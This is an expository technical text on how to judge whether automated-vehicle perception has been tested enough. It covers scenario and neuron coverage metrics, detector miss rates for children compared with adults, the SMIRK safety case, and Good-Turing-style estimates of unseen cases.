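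According to Schallau and colleagues, Amersbach and Winner calculated in 2019 how many concrete scenarios a validation would require for specified parameter ranges. They also argued that developers must specify functional scenarios, such as changing lane or following another vehicle, which describe a situation in words without fixing any numbers. Any such calculation depends on how finely someone divides the ranges, as the rise from 1,728 tests to 13,824 shows.

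### Measuring coverage in recorded drives

Coverage can also show which situations a collection of driving data contains. Many developers derive their tests from such data, so a situation missing from the recordings is likely to be missing from the tests.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp used HighD, a set of vehicle movements that researchers had extracted from drone films of German motorways. It covers more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six locations. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and searched its surroundings for ten categories of scenario, such as another vehicle cutting in. They also used 18 tags, including "truck" and "changing lane left". The ten categories and 18 tags make 180 cells, and their first measure asks whether each cell has at least n examples:

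coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N) / (180 × n)

N is the number of scenarios in a cell, and the sum runs over all 180 cells. Because the formula counts at most n examples per cell, 100,000 scenes of following another car cannot make up for a missing lane change. Coverage was 100 per cent for n = 10, since even the rarest cell had 12 examples. For n = 100, the published counts give about 97 per cent. These figures are for motorway traffic with only cars and trucks, so they don't measure coverage of scenes with children or dogs.

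Their second measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario category, which was about 75 per cent. In the other moments, no vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories described, or there was no other vehicle nearby. Adding one category, "no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100 per cent without any more driving. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp point out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also cover every moment but could still leave out important information.

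Schallau and colleagues tested their tree on city traffic in the driving simulator CARLA. They recorded 100 runs of five minutes each, with random weather, times of day and maps, up to 200 vehicles and up to 30 pedestrians. Taking each vehicle in turn as the automated car gave them 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments. The same segments gave very different results depending on which part of the tree they counted:

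| Features counted | Share of classes seen |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs, with related driving | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all environmental conditions | over 90% |
| Other road users, with related driving | 72% |
| Roads and other road users together | 48% |
| The full tree | 26% |

The segments covered every class of road after about a tenth of the data, but 3,702 classes of the full tree never appeared. More driving of the same kind would have filled the gaps slowly. When Schallau and colleagues counted roads and other road users together, three quarters of the segments fell into 15 of the 175 classes seen.

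A list of 3,702 missing classes is too long to study, so the researchers looked for pairs of features that never appeared together. One pair was a yield sign and heavy traffic, because the only junction with a yield sign in the three maps was on a small side road where heavy traffic was unlikely. A tester can fill that gap by adding a map with a yield sign at a busier junction. The experiment used the simulator's own record of where everything was. On a real street, the classifier would have to rely on imperfect perception, so if the perception system missed a child, the count would omit the child too.

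Labelling real drives by hand is slow. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that researchers at Stanford University and the automated-vehicle company Nuro built to do it automatically. They took 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from a fleet of automated vehicles. The labels were conflict types, such as rear-end and head-on, from an American study of human driving.

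The researchers fine-tuned a large image-and-text model on 8,000 labelled scenes, then used it to label 80,000 more. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce those labels from data that the car's perception system had already computed. They scored both models by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect model. The large model scored 0.84 and SCOUT 0.80. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

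These scores are weaker evidence about human judgement than they seem, because the labels that Yildiz and colleagues treat as human came from a mostly automated annotator designed by experts. They also report 68 conflict types, but the counts they list for the groups they used add up to 75. This discrepancy matters for a measure that divides by the number of types on the list. The headings in those groups describe how paths meet, as in "turn across path", and none distinguishes a child from a dog. The results are about the accuracy of the labels and include no coverage figure for the fleet.

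Labelling errors can make coverage look better than it is. Suppose a rare conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes, but the labelling tool reports it by mistake once in every 10,000. The tool will report about nine false examples, and the verifiers will mark the conflict as covered even though the data contains no case of it. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp warn of the same problem with false detections in their own method.

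Verifiers who find a gap in their test cases may be able to fill it without waiting to record a real scene. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that Nuro generated from a plain-language description to fill a gap in its ODD coverage. This would be a quick way to obtain a scene of a child crawling at dusk, but it helps only if the perception system responds to the synthetic child as it would to a real one.

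### What a full list is worth

The choice of values can hide the mistake that the verifiers most need to find. Suppose they merge "crawling child" and "dog" into a single value, "low shape". The list shrinks from 259 pairs to 239, and a suite that uses a dog every time can reach 100 per cent coverage without ever putting a crawling child in front of the car. An engineer who was thinking about lidar might have merged the two in good faith, because they are about the same height and appear in the same places.

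Finer values would solve this particular problem, but they would not have helped the verifiers find an attribute missing from the list, such as the yellow clothing described earlier. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp similarly distinguish the ODD from the conditions a car meets in use, and they leave measuring how well the ODD covers those conditions to future research. Complete coverage of the ODD therefore gives no evidence about a condition that its description leaves out.

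Coverage also gives every item the same weight, regardless of how often it occurs or how much harm a mistake would do. A paper bag in daylight counts as much as a crawling child at dusk, so a coverage percentage cannot be converted into a probability of failure.

Defenders of coverage can accept all of this and still find it useful. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp propose using it to find missing data or scenarios and as one part of an argument that the tests are adequate. Their experiment revealed a missing category, and the simulated city drives revealed a missing kind of junction, neither of which would have shown up in a total of kilometres driven. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues also criticise mileage as a measure, because repeated trips on quiet motorways add distance but few new situations.

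Measuring coverage also requires verifiers to write down their choices. An outside reviewer who sees "low shape" in a list of objects can ask why it includes both children and dogs, and can require separate tests. A total of ten million kilometres driven does not show the reviewer any such choices. Reviewers can make these checks only if the verifiers publish the list with the coverage percentage, including the values they merged and the combinations they excluded. The verifiers should also finalise the list before testing starts, because otherwise they can reach 100 per cent by deleting whatever they have not tested.

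A gap in coverage is a good reason to keep testing, for example when a crawling child at dusk can occur within the operational design domain (ODD) and no test includes one. Full coverage is a much weaker reason to stop, because the list of situations may be too short or too coarse, and the coverage percentage does not measure that. There is also no agreed threshold below 100%. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp consider full coverage not always practical or necessary, and they leave suitable thresholds to future work.

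## Covering the network's behaviour and its test data

A list of street situations does not show how much of the trained network the tests have exercised, or which people appear in the test images. Researchers have tried to measure both, and some have treated a high score as a sign that testing is thorough.

### Why running every line proves little

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Suppose a program contains the rule "if the object is under 80 centimetres tall, treat it as an animal". If a tester tries only adults, the instruction to treat the object as an animal never runs, and coverage stays below 100%.

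A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the output on. The same code runs for every image, and the network uses its weights, rather than a rule in the code, to tell a child from a dog. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the networks tested, one randomly chosen input ran all of the code while activating fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons.

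### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting the neurons instead. A test activates a neuron if the neuron's output exceeds a threshold t that the tester chooses. For a set of tests T and a network with neurons N, neuron coverage is

NC = (number of neurons with output above t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons in N)

Take one layer of six neurons, with outputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, and three test images:

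| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking child | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Crawling child | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With t = 0.5, the first two images activate neurons 1, 2, 3 and 6, so coverage is 67 per cent. Coverage is 33 per cent with t = 0.75 and 100 per cent with t = 0. A tester who had promised to stop at full coverage could therefore stop after two images by setting the threshold t to 0.

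Later researchers proposed finer measures, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them. The table applies these to the same six neurons, assuming that each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 1 in training.

| Measure | What the tester counts | First two images | Added by the crawling child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | Neurons above the threshold | 4 of 6 | Nothing |
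| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | Quarters of each neuron's training range | 10 of 24 | Nothing |
| Boundary coverage | Regions above and below each training range | 0 of 12 | Nothing |
| Top-k coverage, k = 2 | Neurons that have been among the two most active in their layer | 4 of 6 | Nothing |

The image of the crawling child adds no coverage because each neuron has already produced the same output for one of the other images. It is new only in making neurons 1 and 2 highly active at the same time. Some measures do account for combinations of neurons. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one that counts pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, checking whether a change of sign in the first affects the sign of the second.

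### Measuring surprise

Surprise adequacy compares a test image's whole pattern of activations with the patterns that the training images produced. One way to do this uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the list of activations for the test image, μ is the average of that list over the training images, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. Suppose that neurons 1 and 2 each averaged 0.5 in training with a standard deviation of 0.3, and had a correlation of −0.9, so that one was usually low when the other was high. On these two neurons, the walking child is at a distance of 1.4 and the dog at 1.1, but the crawling child, which the counts in the table missed, is at 4.5.

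A distance has no maximum, so testers set a lower and an upper limit and divide the range between them into buckets. Surprise coverage is the percentage of buckets that contain a test. With ten buckets between 0 and 5, the three images fill two of them, or 20 per cent. If the tester raises the upper limit to 10 and keeps buckets of the same width, coverage falls to 10 per cent. A high distance also doesn't mean that a test is relevant, since a photograph of a kitchen would have a high distance for a driving network too.

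A newer measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), avoids thresholds and buckets by adding up the variances and covariances of the neurons' outputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC cannot serve as a stopping rule because it has no upper limit and extra tests can lower it. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests that give +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. To prevent such drops, NLC's inventors ignored any test that did not raise the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest.

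### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption directly. They used eight networks: four that read handwritten digits, two that sort small photographs into ten classes, and two that choose a steering angle from a road image. They began with two standard adversarial attacks, methods that alter an image slightly so that the network gets it wrong. Then they added a term that rewarded the attack for spreading activity more evenly across a layer, which raised neuron coverage. By varying the settings they produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images, and they looked at how coverage correlated with three qualities of a suite:

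| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations, of 64 | Negative correlations, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeeded | 2 | 33 |
| How natural the images looked | 1 | 44 |
| How evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes | 3 | 21 |

Raising coverage was thus more likely to make a suite worse than better. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making high coverage the goal when generating tests, but they stress that these findings are correlations and do not call the measure useless.

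Pei and colleagues reported that their coverage-guided method found thousands of errors. In one, a network correctly steered left on a road image, but steered right into a guardrail when the researchers darkened the image. But their method also searched for inputs on which several networks disagreed, so the errors alone do not show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes this objection to earlier results in general and attributes the faults they reported to the search for adversarial inputs.

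A successful attack is also a poor stand-in for an ordinary failure, such as a detector missing a child at dusk, because nobody has altered the pixels to deceive the car. Evidence on unaltered inputs is scarcer. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports a finding of no significant correlation between measures based on neuron outputs and errors on natural inputs. Surprise coverage did correlate with error detection in one of the studies reviewed. Another study in the survey found both neuron coverage and surprise adequacy less sensitive to errors than mutation testing, in which testers alter copies of a network and check whether the tests can tell them from the original.

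*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, covers language models. It found that inputs the models got wrong added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with random noise. Coverage rose mainly because an input was new, whether or not the model handled it correctly. The measures were better at recognising variety, tracking the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and the range of categories in 30. These results may not carry over to cameras, but they suggest a modest use for coverage in detecting when new images mostly repeat the old ones.

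Nobody can yet tell how well any of these measures predicts real failures because, as Kim and colleagues point out, there is no comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks. A verifier who stops at 90 per cent neuron coverage therefore has no evidence that either the covered 90 per cent or the remaining 10 per cent matters for finding real failures.

### Who is in the test images

Verifiers can also count what the images show, using attributes like those in the list of situations. This coverage is easier to interpret, since a reviewer learns more from finding that no image shows a crawling child than from finding that no image activates a particular neuron.

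Two published collections show how much such data can leave out. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) added labels for the people in 8,311 street images from four existing data sets. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) generated their own images for SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator.

| Attribute | Street images (Li and colleagues) | SMIRK's simulated images |
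|---|---|---|
| Age | 19,524 adults, 591 children | Seven adult figures, one boy |
| Size or distance | At least 50 pixels tall | 10 to 100 metres away |
| Posture | Varied, but not labelled | Upright only |
| Clothing | Not labelled | One outfit per figure |
| Light | 4,409 images by day, 1,524 by night | Clear day, sun overhead |
| Occlusion | Little or none | Only by the edge of the picture |
| Who settled the labels | Two annotators and an arbitrator | The simulator |

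Neither collection can test for the child in the running example. Li and colleagues left out people who were clearly hidden, because annotators could not judge their age with confidence. They also counted images taken at dusk as day images, so a weakness at dusk would not show up separately. SMIRK's designers did not intend it to recognise anyone sitting or lying down, let alone crawling.

Leaving out the hard images makes labels more reliable and tests easier. The two annotators agreed well on the ages of the people who were kept, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.828 and 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But children are so rare that many of them can be doubtful cases even when kappa is high. The night images from one data set contain 4,165 adults and 68 children, with a kappa of 0.847. If each annotator marked about that share of people as children,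 they disagreed about roughly 20 people. An arbitrator joined the discussion to settle such cases, and those decisions could noticeably change a miss rate calculated from 68 children.

### How often detectors missed children

Li and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on these images. They counted a person as detected if the detector's box and the labelled box shared more than half of the area they covered together.

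| Detector and images | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight, all images | 23.75% | 43.89% |
| Average of eight, by day | 18.80% | 41.25% |
| Average of eight, by night | 37.72% | 63.20% |
| Faster R-CNN, all images | 5.24% | 26.06% |
| PRNet, all images | 44.69% | 61.25% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20.14 percentage points. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found clearly worse performance on children. Li and colleagues suggest size as the reason, since children fill fewer pixels and the people the detectors missed tended to be small in the picture. Research has since turned to posture and concealment, which *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines.

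These figures come from research models that each judge single camera images, so they do not give the miss rate of any car on the road. A car can combine several sensors and has many chances to detect a child as it approaches. The comparison between children and adults is more informative, because it uses the same detectors and rules for both groups.

An overall score would have concealed the gap. Faster R-CNN missed 5.24 per cent of 19,524 adults, or about 1,023, and 26.06 per cent of 591 children, or 154. Its overall miss rate is

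(1,023 + 154) / 20,115 = 5.9 per cent

This is close to the rate for adults alone, because children make up less than 3 per cent of the people in the images. If the detector had missed every child, the overall rate would have been only 8.0 per cent. The detector would still have met a pass mark of "no more than 10 per cent missed".

Separate pass marks for children, and then for children at night, could remedy this, but each would rest on fewer images. The published percentages imply that only 71 of the 591 children appeared at night. Faster R-CNN missed 24 of them, or 34 per cent. Even if the 71 are a fair sample of children at night, there are so few that the usual 95 per cent interval for the miss rate runs from about 24 to 45 per cent.

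### SMIRK's argument that its data suffice

Borg and colleagues tried to show that a data set was good enough for its purpose. They published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They followed AMLAS, a University of York method that calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence. To keep the task manageable, they chose a very narrow operational design domain: a rural road on a clear day, a speed of up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

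Borg and colleagues started from the requirement that the car brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From this they derived requirements for the network, such as missing no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and then requirements for the data under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They built on an earlier set of requirements, but replaced its requirement for "sufficient" data with criteria a reviewer can check, such as coverage of all types of pedestrian in the domain and all distances from 10 to 100 metres.

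A script then moved each of eight human figures through 616 scenarios, varying speed, direction and position, for a total of 4,928. The data for developing the network included three adult figures, and the developers' own tests used two more. The boy, a businesswoman and a road worker appeared only in the final verification data, which separate engineers used. Although the network had never trained on a child, it and its safety checks found the boy in 99.4 per cent of the relevant images within 80 metres. That is good evidence that training on adults carried over to this boy, but all 69,301 images in the children's category show the same figure, so they provide little evidence about other children.

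A reviewer can find gaps by checking the data against the requirements. The data must include pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running, but the slowest speed in the script is 1 metre per second. The data must also have a fair balance of ages. The boy appears in an eighth of all the scenarios, which is close to the share of children and teenagers in fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden, but he appears in none of the training data.

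The published counts also show a weak subgroup. On its own, the network raised too many false alarms, so SMIRK includes a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. This brought false alarms below the limit but also rejected 2,762 correct detections of people, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were of the road worker, a type of figure absent from the training data. The miss rate for all three figures together was 3.2 per cent, well below the 7 per cent limit. There were about 29,000 images of each figure in that range, so the rate for the road worker alone was between 8 and 9 per cent. Borg and colleagues identified children as the most troublesome group and confirmed that the requirements held for them, but did not report a separate close-range rate for the road worker.

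For the tests of the complete braking system, the team cut 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios, aiming for full pair coverage. Pairing each of the six pedestrian figures with each of the five walking directions takes 30 tests, so the 25 scenarios miss some pairs. For example, no test has the boy walking straight towards the car. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead.

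Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met its requirements. The only objects in its simulated data other than people were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. The researchers regard this lack of variety as a limit of simulated data, and they consider it an open question how to specify what a simulated data set should contain besides people. SMIRK's data include no dogs, so testing on them cannot show whether the network would tell a dog from a child.

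## Stopping when new kinds of case stop appearing

Coverage is the share of a finished list of kinds of case that has been tested. Verifiers can instead leave the list open, add each new kind when a car encounters it, and track how fast the list grows. In the first week on residential streets, almost every trip will add a new kind, such as a crawling child or a dog on a long lead. A year later, weeks may go by without an addition. If the cars now rarely encounter a new kind, the kinds still missing from the list must together be rare on those streets.

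Ecologists use a catch of insects to estimate how many insect species live in a forest. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to software testing. He hypothesized that the rare species already discovered carry almost all the information about undiscovered species. By the same logic, verifiers learn much more about missing kinds of case from the kinds that have appeared only once or twice than from the adult pedestrians that cars pass thousands of times a day.

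### Allowing for a kind nobody has seen

Hauer and colleagues turned this idea into a stopping rule for collecting driving data. They started from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of football stickers a collector must buy to own every picture in the set. If some pictures are rarer than others, the rarest ones largely decide the answer. The rule has five steps:

1. The verifiers sort R recorded scenarios into types and work out the share of each type.
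2. They add a hypothetical type that nobody has seen, give it a probability p, and scale down the other shares so that the total is still 1.
3. A computer draws types at random until every type has come up at least once, and repeats this many times.
4. The verifiers find S, the number of draws by which a proportion τ of these simulated collections was complete.
5. They stop collecting if R is greater than S.

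The rule concerns only whether the list of types is complete. Hauer and colleagues do not discuss how to decide whether each type has been tested enough.

They tried the rule on four sets of shares. They based the six-type city set on real driving data and made up the other three. With τ = 0.95, the values of S were:

| Data | Known types | Rarest known type | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
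|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, early | 15 | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, later | 45 | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, early | 6 | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, later | 30 | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of these figures follow from a short calculation. The chance that S draws all miss a type of probability p is (1 − p)^S. Setting this equal to 1 − τ gives

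S = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when τ = 0.95

For p = 0.001 this is about 2,995, close to the first three rows. The number of known types hardly matters as long as they are all more common than the hypothetical one. (The formula gives about 299,600 for p = 0.00001, so the two motorway figures in that column are some 11 per cent too high, and the shares do not explain why.)

The later city data require 46,007 samples because the simulated collector also has to find fifteen known types with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Five types with a probability of 0.0001 each would be enough to raise S to about 46,000.

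Waiting for types already on the list to turn up again is a useful safeguard. If a type has turned up only once in R samples, its share is 1/R, so S is at least about 3R and the verifiers cannot stop. They have to continue until every known type has turned up at least three times with τ = 0.95, or at least five times with τ = 0.99.

The decision also depends on p and τ, which the verifiers choose. The later city data contain 50,000 samples. With p = 0.001 and τ = 0.95, S is 46,007, so collection can stop. Raising τ to 0.99 increases S to 62,250, so collection must continue. Hauer and colleagues accept that it is hard to choose p and τ in advance. A type with a probability of 0.0001 per encounter may look negligible to someone with 50,000 samples, but a large fleet would encounter it every day.

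For the later motorway data, Hauer and colleagues conclude with 99 per cent probability that no unseen type with a probability of 0.0001 or higher exists. Their calculation shows only that, if one such type existed, there was a 99 per cent chance that the data would contain it. To estimate how likely it is that none exists, the verifiers would also need some prior idea of how many such types there were.

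Waiting for a long run of encounters with nothing new is a worse rule. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 is of a new kind, and that this rate barely falls because so many kinds are missing. A run of 2,995 encounters chosen in advance has only a 5 per cent chance of containing nothing new. But testers who continue until they see a run of that length with nothing new will need about 19,000 encounters on average, and the missing mass will have barely fallen. They should therefore fix the start and length of the run beforehand.

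### Counting the kinds seen once

The Good-Turing estimate does not require anyone to guess p. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while working on the German Enigma ciphers. If f₁ is the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once in n encounters, then

estimated missing mass = f₁ / n

To see why, take a kind i with probability pᵢ. It turns up exactly once in n independent encounters with probability n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), because the single appearance can be in any of n places. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n gives

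E[f₁] / n = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

Each term on the right is the probability of a kind multiplied by the chance that it does not appear in n − 1 encounters, so the sum is the expected missing mass after n − 1 encounters. The same argument works without algebra. If we pick one of the n encounters at random, its kind is absent from all the others exactly when that kind has appeared only once, which has probability f₁/n.

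Suppose verifiers have recorded 20,000 encounters and 30 kinds have turned up exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 30 / 20,000, or 0.15 per cent, so about one encounter in 667 would be of a new kind. In a fleet with 10 million encounters a day, 15,000 would be of kinds that the verifiers have never seen. If the cars failed in one in 1,000 of those, there would be 15 failures a day.

The estimate works even with the heavy tails described earlier. In the example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, about 100 kinds appeared exactly once in a million encounters. Dividing 100 by a million gives the true rate of one surprise in 10,000 encounters.

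The number of kinds seen exactly twice, f₂, helps to show how much further testing would achieve. Böhme uses an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao, which puts the number of undiscovered kinds at about f₁² / (2f₂) or more, and a related formula for the missing mass after further tests. Two lists with the same missing mass today can have different prospects:

| | 15 kinds seen twice | 3 kinds seen twice |
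|---|---|---|
| Kinds seen once in 20,000 encounters | 30 | 30 |
| Estimated missing mass now | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated number of missing kinds | 30 | 150 |
| Predicted missing mass after 20,000 more encounters | 0.06% | 0.12% |

In the second case the missing probability is spread over a larger number of rarer kinds, so doubling the testing reduces it by only about a fifth. Böhme cites a rule of thumb that predictions should not extend beyond twice the current sample size.

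### How far the estimate can be wrong

Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove a limit on the error that holds for any distribution of kinds, provided that the encounters are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ f₁/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

The proof accounts for random variation in both the estimate, f₁/n, and the missing mass. Changing one encounter can alter the estimate by at most 2/n, which limits how far it strays from its average. An earlier theorem limits how far the missing mass strays from its average.

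For 30 kinds in 20,000 encounters and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 3.57 percentage points, so the verifiers can be confident only that the missing mass is below 3.7 per cent, about 25 times the estimate. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 25 million encounters, and each further halving of the margin would take four times as many.

This bound is loose because it must hold for every possible distribution, including some in which a large share of encounters are new. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the Good-Turing estimate between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For 20,000 encounters, that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.56 percentage points, still several times the estimate of 0.15 per cent.

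The uncertainty is usually smaller in ordinary cases. If the kinds seen once come from many rare kinds, their count varies roughly like any count of rare events. For a count of 30, a standard 95 per cent interval for the expected value runs from about 20 to 43. Dividing by 20,000 gives an average missing mass of 0.10 to 0.21 per cent for samples of this size.

Statisticians have derived tighter bounds that take account of the distribution. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) considers the best earlier bound to be the one in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), by Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian. But Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out that no estimator can estimate the missing mass with small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. This matters for safety because an error of 0.0001 is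 harmless if the true missing mass is 0.01 but serious if it is 0.000001.

Better formulas help a little. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, found that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how many kinds have appeared once, twice, three times and so on. They used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters its best candidates, to find a formula suited to each sample. The mean squared error of their formulas was about 80 per cent of Good-Turing's, so the typical error was about 11 per cent smaller.

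### What software testers have learned

Böhme studied fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds generated inputs to other software and checks for crashes. He treated the path that an input takes through the code as its species. In one week, a fuzzer called AFL ran 973 million inputs through libjpeg-turbo, a library that handles JPEG images. AFL found 5,392 paths and no crashes. Chao's estimator put the total at 5,408 paths, so AFL had found about 99.7 per cent of the paths it could reach.

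A tester could have used the estimate to decide when to stop. It was 77.6 per cent after 12 hours and 97.7 per cent after a day, and six more days added only two percentage points.

Böhme also connects missing mass with the probability of failure. For a perception system, the verifiers would include the result in the definition of each kind, so that "crawling child, detected" and "crawling child, missed" were different kinds. If no test has failed, every kind that involves a failure is still unseen, so the probability of failure can't exceed the missing mass. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) likewise treats the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the probability of an input that exposes an error.

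The estimate can be too low, though. Suppose 20,000 encounters fall into ten kinds, each seen about 2,000 times, with no failures. No kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. But a system that fails on average once in 10,000 encounters has a 13.5 per cent chance of completing 20,000 without a failure. Verifiers therefore need to add a margin for chance. The argument also covers only failures that the test oracle can recognise.

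Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found fairly low bias and high precision. However, one forecast for libjpeg-turbo was much too low. After ten minutes, the tests had run 70.5 per cent of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 per cent, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. The fuzzer AFL adapts its inputs to what it has already discovered, so the probabilities of different species change during the run, while the estimators assume they stay constant.

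Researchers have not settled how accurate these methods are on large programs, because for most real programs nobody knows the true amount of reachable code to compare the estimates with. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier studies for using substitutes, either the level at which coverage stopped rising or results from small programs that a fuzzer could exhaust.

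Their paper proposes a better test of 12 estimators but gives no results yet. They intend to generate large programs with a known amount of reachable code, then check whether that amount lies within each estimator's 90 per cent interval. They will also use 32 real programs and group the inputs into periods of different lengths, such as 15 minutes and an hour. An estimate that changes substantially with period length would be unreliable, because the program stays the same.

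### Enough examples of a known kind

Recordings can include every kind of case without showing the full variety within each kind. For example, a car might have met crawling children only on dry pavements and at low speed. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) measures how well driving data describe activities such as braking, which it treats as the building blocks of scenarios.

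They describe each braking by its average deceleration, its total change in speed and its final speed. From n recorded examples they estimate the probability density f̂ of these values, which shows how common each combination is. The measure of completeness is the expected error of that estimate compared with the true density f:

MISE = E[ ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x))² dx ]

MISE stands for mean integrated squared error, and a smaller value means more complete data. Because f is unknown, de Gelder and colleagues approximate the error from the estimated density, the number of examples and the amount of smoothing.

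They applied the method to 60 hours of driving by 20 people, which included about 2,800 brakings that did not end in a full stop. For an error of 0.003, about 800 brakings were enough if they assumed that deceleration was independent of the other two values. From the same recordings, they estimated that without this assumption they would need about 28,000, ten times as many as they had.

The required error is also a choice. De Gelder and colleagues suggest 0.01 for studying normal driving and around 0.001 for accurate analysis of edge cases. Extending their fitted curves far beyond the data gives an estimate of about 54,000 brakings to reach 0.001 with the independence assumption, and about 13 million without it. At the rate in their recordings, collecting 13 million brakings would take over 30 years of continuous driving.

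The error measure also gives little weight to rare values, because even a large relative error adds little to the squared error where the true density is close to zero. The method also cannot detect an activity that no one recorded. De Gelder and colleagues recognise that finding missing classes of scenario is a separate task. They compare it to the problem of unseen species in ecology and leave it to future work.

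### Splitting and merging kinds

The estimates depend heavily on how finely the verifiers divide the encounters. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 encounters involve dogs, and "dog" is a single kind. A colleague then divides dogs by posture, size and coat into 60 kinds, of which 25 have been seen once. Another colleague instead merges the 30 kinds seen once into "other low object".

| List | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
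|---|---|---|
| Original list | 30 | 0.15% |
| Dogs divided by posture, size and coat | 55 | 0.28% |
| Rare kinds merged into "other low object" | 0 | 0% |

The recordings and the car are the same in all three rows. Splitting kinds more finely prolongs testing, and merging them can end it in an afternoon. Because no two camera images are identical, a verifier who treated each image as its own kind would always estimate a missing mass of 100 per cent. A verifier with a single kind called "object" would never find anything new.

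Each estimate can be correct for its own list. If "other low object" includes everything from a crawling child to a cardboard box, the car will meet few objects that fit nowhere on the list. But the verifiers will know little about what the car will do when it meets a low object of this type. Hauer and colleagues note a similar problem with software that sorts scenarios automatically, because the number of types depends on how the software measures similarity.

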